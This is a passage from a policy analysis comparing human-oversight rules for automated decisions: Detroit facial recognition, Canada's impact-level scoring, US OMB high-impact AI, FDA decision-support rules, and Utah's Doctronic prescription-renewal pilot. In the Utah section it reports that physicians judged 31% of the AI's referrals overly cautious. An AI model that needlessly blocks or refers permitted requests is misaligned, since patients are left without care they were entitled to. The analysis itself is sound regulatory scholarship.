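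Wrong leads may be very common. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said that the technology would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if police used it by itself. If this offhand estimate is roughly right, detectives would have to investigate 24 innocent people for every culprit, and each of those innocent people would depend on a detective to look for evidence in their favour.

These people would also be disproportionately Black. The complaint in Williams's case cites a federal study of facial recognition programs that found false positive rates up to 100 times higher for faces from some countries than from others, with the highest rates for West African, East African and East Asian people. All three people known to have been wrongfully arrested in Detroit by June 2024 were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan. A careful second examiner can remove some wrong candidates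 but doesn't control who appears on the list.

By 2023, at least 20 US jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, had banned their police from using facial recognition, according to the complaint. Ricardo Arroyo, who sponsored Boston's ban, cited racial bias and a "chilling effect on civil liberties", and the city's police commissioner did not oppose him. It is easier to check compliance with a ban than with Detroit's protocol, because any search is a violation and nobody has to judge the evidence. But a ban would have to cover requests to other agencies, because Detroit's officers didn't run the search that led to Williams's arrest and a ban on their own use would not have prevented it.

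A ban seems right for theft, and Detroit effectively has one. The few extra shoplifters police might catch don't justify the risk of jailing people like Williams. The benefit is much larger for murder and rape, and Detroit's requirement of independent evidence before a line-up is a plausible way to get that benefit. The case for keeping the tool would be stronger if the department published its audit and how many leads turned out to be wrong.

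## Canada's four impact levels and the single US category for government AI

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy that took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to publish a risk assessment before they start using an automated decision system. A questionnaire score places the system in one of four levels, which determines whether a person must make the final decision. US federal agencies have a single category, "high-impact" AI, with the same minimum practices for every system in it.

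### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, roughly one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system stays within the directive even if a human reviews its output, whereas adding a reviewer can take a system outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* expressly includes cases where an officer makes the final decision, and even software that only summarises a file for that officer.

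Canada's requirements also cover software that uses simple rules instead of AI, if it replaces or assists human judgment. A points-based score like Virginia's sentencing worksheet would probably be covered if a Canadian department automated it. A program that only checks whether an applicant meets a regulation's age requirement of 18 would not be.

Under the guide, a department must reassess a system if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities or starts using it on a different group of people. Security patches don't require reassessment, nor does retraining that leaves the system working much as before.

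### How answers become a level

Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the tool and oversees departments' compliance.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the risk questions. Departments must state, for example, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether the system's task requires judgment, and whether the effects of a decision are reversible. They rate the possible effect on people's health from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and explain the rating in writing. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways to challenge a decision.

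The raw score is the total from the risk questions. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

The requirements in this table come from a draft amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, and the final wording may differ from the draft in places.

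| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | As for level I | People review the output, and a person makes the final decision | As for level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
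| Notice | A plain-language notice | As for level I | The notice must also direct people to a published explanation | As for level III |
| Training | How to use and explain the system in general terms | As for level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | As for level III |
| Approval | The senior official in charge of the programme | As for level I | The head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

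Before the amendment, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels, with "specific human intervention points" along the way. It was looser than the amended version on other matters, requiring no notice or training at level I and no special approval at levels I and II.

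### A triage tool in a federal prison

Suppose Canada's federal prison service wants software to sort prisoners' requests for medical care. The software would read each request and the prisoner's health record, then decide by itself who sees a nurse that day. This table uses real questions with invented points.

| Risk area | One of the questions | Answer | Points for the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|
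| Project | Is this an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes | 12 of 22 |
| System | Who developed the system? | A private company | 9 of 17 |
| Algorithm | Will the process be difficult to interpret or explain? | Yes | 9 of 15 |
| Decision | Which category does the decision belong to? | Health-related services | 5 of 8 |
| Impact | Are the impacts of the decision reversible? | Difficult to reverse | 34 of 52 |
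| Data | Will the system use personal information? | Yes | 27 of 55 |
| Total | | | 96 of 169 |

A raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum. If the prison service earns 61 mitigation points, that score stands and the tool is in level III, so a nurse must make the final decision on each request. If it earns one more point, the deduction reduces the score to 81.6, or 48%, and the tool moves to level II. The software may then refuse a prisoner's request without a nurse seeing it.

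This result is strange because the extra point could come from consulting another group, which is worthwhile but won't help a prisoner whose chest pain the software has misread. Any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 can lose its human decision-maker in the same way. If a department earns the deduction, its system reaches level IV, where ministers have to approve it, only at a raw score of about 151, or 89% of the maximum.

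The deduction gives departments a reason to test their data and set up an appeal process early, but it would do less harm if it affected only peer review and approval. Audit trails and privacy safeguards might justify a lighter approval process, but they can't replace a nurse who notices that a patient is getting worse.

The decision and impact areas together are worth 60 points, or 36% of the total, so a system could get the highest possible score for potential harm and still stay in level II if it scored no more than 24 of the 109 points available elsewhere. Most systems that could do serious harm would probably score higher than that because they use personal data, but a simple, well-documented tool that uses data the department already holds might not.

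### What an outsider can check

Publishing the assessment gives outsiders a specific claim to test, which they lacked in Virginia and California. If a department publishes a level III score and its logs show refusals that no officer opened, it has broken the directive. Outsiders can also dispute the score itself. For example, if the department rated a missed appointment as "likely reversible", a prisoners' charity could cite the case of someone who died waiting.

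Some of the published assessments cover modest tools. Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that manages employment insurance work shows a score of 30 and level I, on an older version of the questionnaire. The department therefore didn't need to get a peer review or notify claimants, and no officer had to take part directly in each decision. A claimant who thinks the software delayed a payment can at least find out that the government considered this use low-risk, and dispute that assessment.

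Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* put an AI assistant for a backlog of civil servants' pay cases in level II. The department's later version, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for backlog reduction*, states that pay staff keep "decision-making authority" over how they use the data, which level II doesn't require. The department could later lawfully let the assistant settle cases alone, as long as it updated its assessment and the new score stayed below level III.

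The score is a much weaker guide to the quality of human review. At level III, an officer who approves 300 refusals in a morning counts as having made the final decision in each case. The draft amendment is better on this point than most of the American statutes, because it requires people to review each output "for accuracy and appropriateness". It also requires departments to document the system's outputs and every human override, and to use these records to find and correct problems. An auditor could calculate the override rate from them, though the rate alone proves little. Neither version of the directive sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Green's objection that people are poor at spotting an algorithm's errors also applies to Canadian officers.

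### The incentive to score low

The official who approves the assessment normally runs the programme that would use the system. That official knows that a level III score means paying people to make each decision, training them repeatedly and asking the head of the department for approval. Many of the answers are matters of opinion, such as whether an effect on health is "moderate" or "high". In the prison example, the official could move the tool to level II by choosing answers that score 12 points lower, without lying or relying on the mitigation questions.

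The secretariat makes this worse by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A prison service that has never studied what happens to wrongly sorted patients can therefore get a lower score than one that studied the problem and found serious harm. Choosing the highest-scoring option would be safer, because a department could then lower its score by finding out the answer.

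Peer review can catch some of this. Under the draft amendment, the experts examine the assessment as well as the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary of it. But a level I system gets no peer review, so a department that understates the risk enough to reach that level also avoids the reviewers most likely to notice. At the higher levels, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department picks its own reviewers and can choose a contractor that it pays.

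Central supervision used to be light. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported in August 2024 that agencies did not have to work with the secretariat's team when completing an assessment, and that an official on the team conceded that quality varied. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists verifying compliance among the aims of the review that led to the 2025 amendment. The draft would require a senior official to approve a summary of how the system complies and send it to the secretariat before the system goes live, so an identifiable official would be responsible for the claim of compliance. But the draft also deleted the section on consequences, which had allowed Treasury Board to use any measure available under Canada's financial administration law.

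Outsiders can examine only the assessments that departments have published. According to the OECD, the government also had to use access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions when it compiled its first register of federal AI systems. If an assessment is missing, the public can't easily tell whether the system is outside the directive or the department ignored its duty.

### Hospitals, courts and most police

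The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover most of the decisions that hospitals, courts and police make about people in Canada, because provinces run hospitals and most courts, and many police forces answer to a province or city. A Toronto hospital could install the triage software from the prison example without answering the federal tool's questions.

The directive also exempts national security systems and some federal bodies, including the tax agency and the armed forces. The government still encourages departments to apply as much of the directive as they safely can to national security systems.

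The directive applies to some law enforcement. The World Privacy Forum found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, had completed one assessment. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* contains the border agency's assessment of a smartphone app that uses facial recognition in a remote reporting programme. The scope guide also lists facial recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny as an example of a covered system. The assessment requirement would apply to a federal officer using such a system but not to a city detective.

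Departments that find a requirement unworkable can seek an exception from a central review board. The senior official in charge of the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request first.

### The American high-impact category

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB listed uses that federal agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing and treating patients and identifying criminal suspects. The memorandum replaced M-24-10 of 2024, which had separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels.

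An agency must follow the same minimum practices for every high-impact system. It must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and offer a remedy or appeal to the people the system affects. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.

Unlike Canada's final-decision rule, a fail-safe doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer. If triage software in a US federal prison received a request with half of the health record missing, a fail-safe could stop the software from ranking the request and send it straight to a nurse. This would protect the patient even if no one had noticed the problem. An inspector could test the fail-safe in minutes by submitting an incomplete record.

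The US oversight requirement is much harder to inspect. One prison could have a nurse approve each ranking, another could have a manager read a monthly report, and both could claim that their oversight is suitable. The monthly report would clearly fail under Canada's level III.

Agencies can also avoid the practices in several ways. An agency can argue that an output is only one factor among many and so not a "principal basis". The word "solely" allows the same kind of argument in Europe. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. That officer must also promote AI in the agency, a conflict of interest much like that of the Canadian official who wants the system and approves its score. Limited pilots can be exempt, whereas Canada's directive applies to a pilot once its outputs affect real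 people.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems followed the practices. They must be ready to report this to OMB. They also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish each impact assessment as Canada does. A patient at a veterans' hospital might therefore find a diagnostic tool in the inventory without learning who checks its output.

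| Question | Canada, levels III and IV | US high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | Systems that score 51% or more | Systems that are a principal basis for significant decisions, with a list of presumed uses |
| Moment | During the process and at the final decision | Not fixed |
| Who | A trained person; no licence specified | Trained operators; no role specified |
| What the person sees | Not specified | Not specified |
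| Power | To override the system and make the final decision | Suitable intervention, and a fail-safe where practicable |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified |
| Record | A published assessment, system outputs and overrides | An impact assessment and an entry in the inventory |
| Breach | Treasury Board measures under the 2023 text | The agency must stop using the system |

### Four levels against one threshold

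Canada's four levels, like the single US category, create only one threshold for human involvement. Levels I and II share one rule, and levels III and IV share another. The extra levels change who approves a system and how many experts examine it, but they don't give the person involved at level IV more time or better information than the person at level III. The two governments differ mainly in how they decide which systems need a human. Canada adds up points, while OMB starts from a list of uses.

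The US list is better than Canada's scoring system for medicine and criminal justice. If software helps to identify a suspect, anyone can see that this use is on the list, and the agency has to explain why the system should not fall in the category. In Canada, the suspect's lawyer would have to work through 65 answers to find out why a similar tool scored 49%. Canada's system also lets a department offset a serious danger with good answers on unrelated subjects, which the US list does not allow.

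Scoring by points works better than a list for unusual systems, because no list can include everything. For example, a wrong answer from the pay assistant could leave a civil servant short of money for months, but few people drafting a list of dangerous AI would think to include it. The questionnaire covers reversibility and economic interests whatever the software is for, so it might catch such a case.

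Grading can also reduce compliance work. With a single category, an agency must do the same minimum work for a tool that flags X-rays and one that barely meets the definition. This gives it a reason to argue that borderline systems don't qualify, and if it succeeds, none of the practices apply. A Canadian department that gets a system moved from level III to level II still has to publish an assessment, consult an expert, and tell people why it refused them.

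Canada could combine the two methods by keeping its questionnaire but automatically placing any system that affects detention or medical care in level III. The score could then raise that level but not lower it. Some harmless tools would get more review than they need, such as one that only reorders X-rays a doctor will read within the hour, but the existing exception process could handle them. In the prison example, a nurse would decide on each request regardless of the department's mitigation points.

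## Medical device rules that set risk classes and test the user's role

Medical device regulators have a scheme that sorts software by the answers to two questions, compared with the 65 risk questions Canada uses for government software. They have also worked on how to find out, before a product goes on sale, whether its users can do what it requires of them, which the laws described so far mostly don't address.

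### Two questions and four categories

Regulators from several countries wrote *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). It assigns each product a category based on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's output is to the decision. Category IV has the greatest potential effect on patients and category I the least.

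| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving care if it guides the next step, including triage, and as informing care if it only supplies options or background.

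The emergency department software that recommends an urgency level to a nurse drives care for people who may be critically ill, so it belongs in category III. A system that detects disease in photos of a diabetic patient's eyes makes a diagnosis. Diabetic eye disease can cause blindness, but usually over years, so the condition is probably serious rather than critical, and this tool is in category III too. An app that stores home blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in category I.

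The triage tool is in category III because it recommends urgency levels to a nurse. If the software assigned the levels by itself, it would be in category IV. The category depends on the developer's statement of what the software is for, so the tool stays in category III even in a hospital where the nurse accepts every recommendation.

The scheme also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without professional support. An eye-screening kit for home use would therefore be in category IV.

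The scheme has no legal force of its own. JD Supra noted in 2014 that it left member countries' legal requirements unchanged, and the United States still uses three device classes that predate it.

### When human review takes software outside device law

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal device regulator, oversees the software at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

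1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns in such signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a healthcare professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

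Software that meets all four criteria does not need FDA review before sale. The eye-screening system analyses images, so it does not qualify, no matter how carefully a doctor checks its results.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by stating the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the data it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. An inspector could open the software and check whether it shows the reviewer each of these items.

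The FDA loosened its interpretation of the test in January 2026. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to stay outside device law. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. This is sensible, because the old rule could push developers to add drugs no doctor would choose. But a single recommendation lets a doctor click "accept" without having to choose between options.

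The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. It had said that software for time-critical decisions did more than make recommendations. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it now says that such software may leave clinicians unable to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Covington expects the practical result to stay the same. National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider the software's level of automation. The new reasoning is better because it accounts for clinicians who can see the evidence but have no time to read it. However, the FDA did not define "time critical", and the guidance still covers only tools for professionals.

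The guidance covers urgency in the patient's condition but not time pressure from the employer. At the California clinic, a physician approves 80 blood pressure recommendations in two minutes. If the software shows each patient's readings and the guideline behind each recommendation, it probably meets all four criteria, because blood pressure treatment can usually wait a day. Congress exempted such software on the assumption that a doctor could check it, but neither the FDA nor a physician working at that pace has done so.

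The FDA has good reasons to judge a product by its intended use. A developer needs to know whether a product is a device before selling it, and can't control how every clinic schedules its doctors. If a product's status depended on each customer's staffing, the same software could be a device in one clinic and not in the next. The FDA also has little practical ability to inspect thousands of doctors' offices. But judging products by intended use leaves the clinic's conduct to laws like AB 1979, which are too vague to deal with it.

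### Testing users along with the product

Manufacturers of devices often have to test whether people can use them safely. IEC 62366-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out a process for this, known as usability engineering. The FDA published its own guidance on the subject, which it calls human factors, in 2016. For triage software, the work would go roughly like this:

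1. The manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, such as triage nurses at a noisy desk who get interrupted every few minutes.
2. It identifies the critical tasks, which for the FDA are those that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. Here they would include noticing a missing vital sign and raising an urgency level that is too low.
3. It tries early versions on a few nurses and fixes the problems they run into.
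4. It tests the finished product on people who represent the real users. The FDA suggests at least 15 from each distinct group. Observers record every use error and near miss on the critical tasks, then ask the person what happened.
5. If a better design could prevent a dangerous error, the manufacturer changes the design and tests it again. An extra warning in the manual is the least reliable fix.

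Suppose 5 of 15 nurses accept the recommended level 4 for a simulated patient whose oxygen reading is dangerously low. In the interviews, they explain that the reading was on another tab. The manufacturer moves it next to the recommended level and repeats the test with new nurses. An inspector who reads the report can see which mistake the testers planted, how many nurses caught it, and what the manufacturer changed. None of the statutes described so far requires comparable evidence about a reviewer.

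A test on 15 people usually finds common errors but misses rare ones. If one nurse in ten would make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is 79%, but if only one in a hundred would make it, the chance falls to 14%. The test also has no fixed pass mark. The manufacturer has to explain each error and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which allows it to interpret the results generously.

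Even a realistic simulation lasts only hours, while a nurse may use the tool for years. During the test she knows that someone is watching, and she hasn't yet built up the trust that misled radiologists in the mammography experiment. The standard also excludes "abnormal use", meaning deliberate conduct that no reasonable interface design could prevent. A manufacturer could argue that this exclusion covers a physician who knowingly approves a list without reading it, though the argument is weaker if the manufacturer supplied the "select all" button.

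The biggest gap is that the FDA can't require a usability test for software that meets the four criteria, because such software is not a device. This is backwards, since exempt software depends more than any other on clinicians noticing its mistakes. A better rule would let a developer claim the exemption only after showing that representative clinicians, given a realistic amount of time, catch a stated share of planted errors. Congress would probably have to write that rule, and small developers would object to the cost, though a test with 15 or 30 clinicians is far cheaper than a clinical trial.

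### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes and upload the images. If the images are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months.

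The main trial, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Existing staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photos after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre graded those images without seeing the software's results.

The software correctly identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it, against targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The confidence interval for detecting disease was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be slightly below the 85% target. The software produced a result for 96.1% of the patients it should have been able to assess.

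Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software refers 87 of them to a specialist and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy people, whom the specialist can reassure. The other 829, including the 13 missed patients, get a negative result that nobody checks.

Having a doctor read all 829 negative scans would cancel most of the benefit, as would rechecking every cleared X-ray. Without the system, many of these patients would probably not be screened, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam. A 12-month wait is also less dangerous when a disease progresses slowly, and the FDA therefore limited who should use the system. Patients who already have symptoms such as blurred vision should not rely on it, nor should pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly.

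The FDA authorised the system without a clinician in the loop because the manufacturer had measured how well it worked without one. The trial tested the software together with the people who would use it. For later products of this type, the FDA also requires human factors testing of how training affects users' performance. Such testing is close to the evidence Green wants from government agencies.

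The evidence does not extend to every clinic. Patients elsewhere may be older or sicker, and a hurried assistant may keep photographing until the software accepts a mediocre image. A clinic could check for these problems by sending 100 negative scans a year to an eye specialist.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah started with human review and planned to withdraw it in stages. Its AI office can suspend state rules so that a company can test a product, and in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It excludes controlled substances and does not allow the software to change a dose.

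A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software compares this with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review each decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

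In January 2026, Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement then required only 250 checks in total, or fewer than two per drug on the list. The state later adopted the stricter requirement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions and with the office's approval.

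That is an improvement, although the groups may be broad. The agreement's drug list puts a thyroid hormone, a gout drug and several diabetes drugs in one "metabolic" class. If the groups follow those classes, physicians could release every drug in a class after seeing very few renewals of some of them.

| Question | US decision-support exemption | Eye screening | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | Software that meets four criteria | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Renewals of listed drugs |
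| Moment | Before the clinician acts | While taking the photos, and after a positive result | Before the renewal in phase one, afterwards in later phases |
| Who | A healthcare professional | A trained operator, then an eye specialist | A Utah-licensed physician |
| What the person sees | The basis for the recommendation | The photos and the result | The information the AI gathered |
| Power | To decide differently | To retake photos, but not to change the result | To stop a renewal in phase one |
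| Time | No minimum, but urgent use counts against exemption | Not specified | Not specified |
| Record | None | Trial and usability results before authorisation | A log of every decision, and monthly agreement rates |
| Breach | The software is a device and the FDA can act | FDA action against the manufacturer | The state can end the pilot |

The agreement's largest omission is a minimum score for its benchmark of how often physicians agree with the AI. Without one, the office could approve the next phase at 85% or refuse it at 95%. The office now says on its website that clinical tools ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate before they move to lighter monitoring.

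For licensing purposes, Utah has allowed the physician's signature to be purely nominal. The office says that a licensed physician's name is on every refill and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But in the agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to take action against a physician solely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient. The patient can still sue.

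### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) heard about the agreement only after the service had started. In April, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that each refill requires a fresh assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every refill.

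This answer defended the first phase but not the plan to move beyond it. The state made a better argument in May. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often approve refills from a queue with little review of each one, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The AI should be compared with those practices, not with an ideal doctor who reads the whole chart. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them may stop taking their medicine.

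The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. A pharmacist who gives an emergency refill may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Outdated records also matter most in long-term treatment, because a drug that was safe last year may not be safe if the patient's kidneys have since got worse. The office still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and document why they decline.

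It proposed much firmer rules for dangerous drugs. Before each refill of certain blood thinners, the software would have to ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new medicines and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, the patient would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would review the case twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. An inspector could check nearly all of this from the records. The state has also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

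The memorandum also addressed liability. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals under the pilot. Otherwise, a patient harmed by a bad renewal might have recovered very little.

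### What the first reviews measured

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to a physician overly cautious.

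The 97% figure favors the AI because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and a second physician looked only when the first had doubts, so the first physician's approvals could not be overturned. Even on these figures, neither physician was satisfied in about 3% of recommended renewals, or roughly two of every 100 requests. In a later phase, those two patients would get their medicine without anyone first asking for the missing information, though the medicine would not necessarily harm them.

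The physicians also judged the cases on information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician would not know about it either, and the two would agree. The office has begun an independent review, which would be more useful if some physicians interviewed the patients themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Doctronic also often cites its AI's 99.2% match with clinicians' treatment plans. This figure comes from 500 urgent care cases in a study co-written by the company's founders. Urgent care is a different task, and in the same study the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

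A batch of 250 is also small for finding rare but serious mistakes. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 renewals a month would approve 120 dangerous ones. A 5% sample would include about six of them, and physicians would review those six only after the pharmacies had the prescriptions.

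The software may change in the meantime. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after the overly cautious results. The agreement's phases are based on the number of patients, regardless of software version, so physicians might check 250 renewals by a cautious version and then release one that approves more. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned of this kind of "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state could address this by restarting the count whenever the approval rules change.

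About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system, though the office thought the safeguards would protect typical users. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term was due to end in October 2026, and an extension required the office's approval.

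Utah has meanwhile authorised tools that do more. Nolla Health's software may diagnose and treat mild acne with approved creams, and another product delivers physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the experiment. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the whole approach a "flawed regulatory playbook", and according to TechTarget he wants a licensing system for AI instead. Outside evaluators will at least carry out technical and clinical checks on new applicants in Utah.

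### The FDA's discussion of generative AI

The FDA told reporters in January that Utah's prescription renewal pilot was outside its remit, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. This position is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own test for exempting decision support software. The software might qualify while a physician reviews each renewal. Once it sends renewals straight to a pharmacy, no professional reviews the basis for its recommendation before it takes effect, so it no longer appears to qualify.

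In August 2026, the FDA used prescribing as an example of what a generative AI device might do autonomously, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The example comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, open for comment until 19 October. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither a rule nor a draft rule.

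The FDA discussion paper, like the IMDRF scheme, rates risk on two scales. One measures the harm that a wrong output could do. The other measures how independently the device acts, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists its steps as general information, information that directs an action, supervised action and fully autonomous action. The risk rating therefore explicitly includes the amount of human involvement. Tools for patients might need tighter controls because patients are less likely to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

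Before sale, a developer would test the device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it in clinical use. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty at that stage if monitoring afterwards is closer. The argument for this is that no trial could cover every request generative AI can respond to. But monitoring helps only if someone notices errors, and Utah's experience suggests that a company's own physicians and a monthly agreement rate are not enough to catch them.

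If supervised tools are regulated less strictly than autonomous ones, a developer could lower its tool's risk rating by adding a supervisor, much as a bank can avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk to the decision process. The FDA could prevent this by requiring usability results for the supervisor as well.

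## The EU AI Act's oversight duties, risk categories and technical standards

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies the same human oversight duty to X-ray software, risk scores for offenders and research tools for judges. The duty covers only "high-risk" systems, the tier just below banned ones. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers must assign competent people to do so. The Act leaves the practical tests to technical standards. Because those standards were late, the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

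### Three tools and the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in its online edition of the Act, gives two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that certain EU laws cover, where those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

Software that marks chest X-rays as suspicious or normal becomes high-risk through product law, because EU medical device rules require an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A simple device that its maker may certify alone doesn't become high-risk this way. Annex III also includes emergency patient triage, so software that recommends urgency levels to nurses would be high-risk under either route.

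In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that stops an infusion pump when it detects air in the line still counts, but AI that only makes the pump more convenient to use normally doesn't. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, and may limit the Act's duties there. The Commission could therefore let evidence under device law replace part of the oversight duty, which may matter more to hospitals than the narrower definition.

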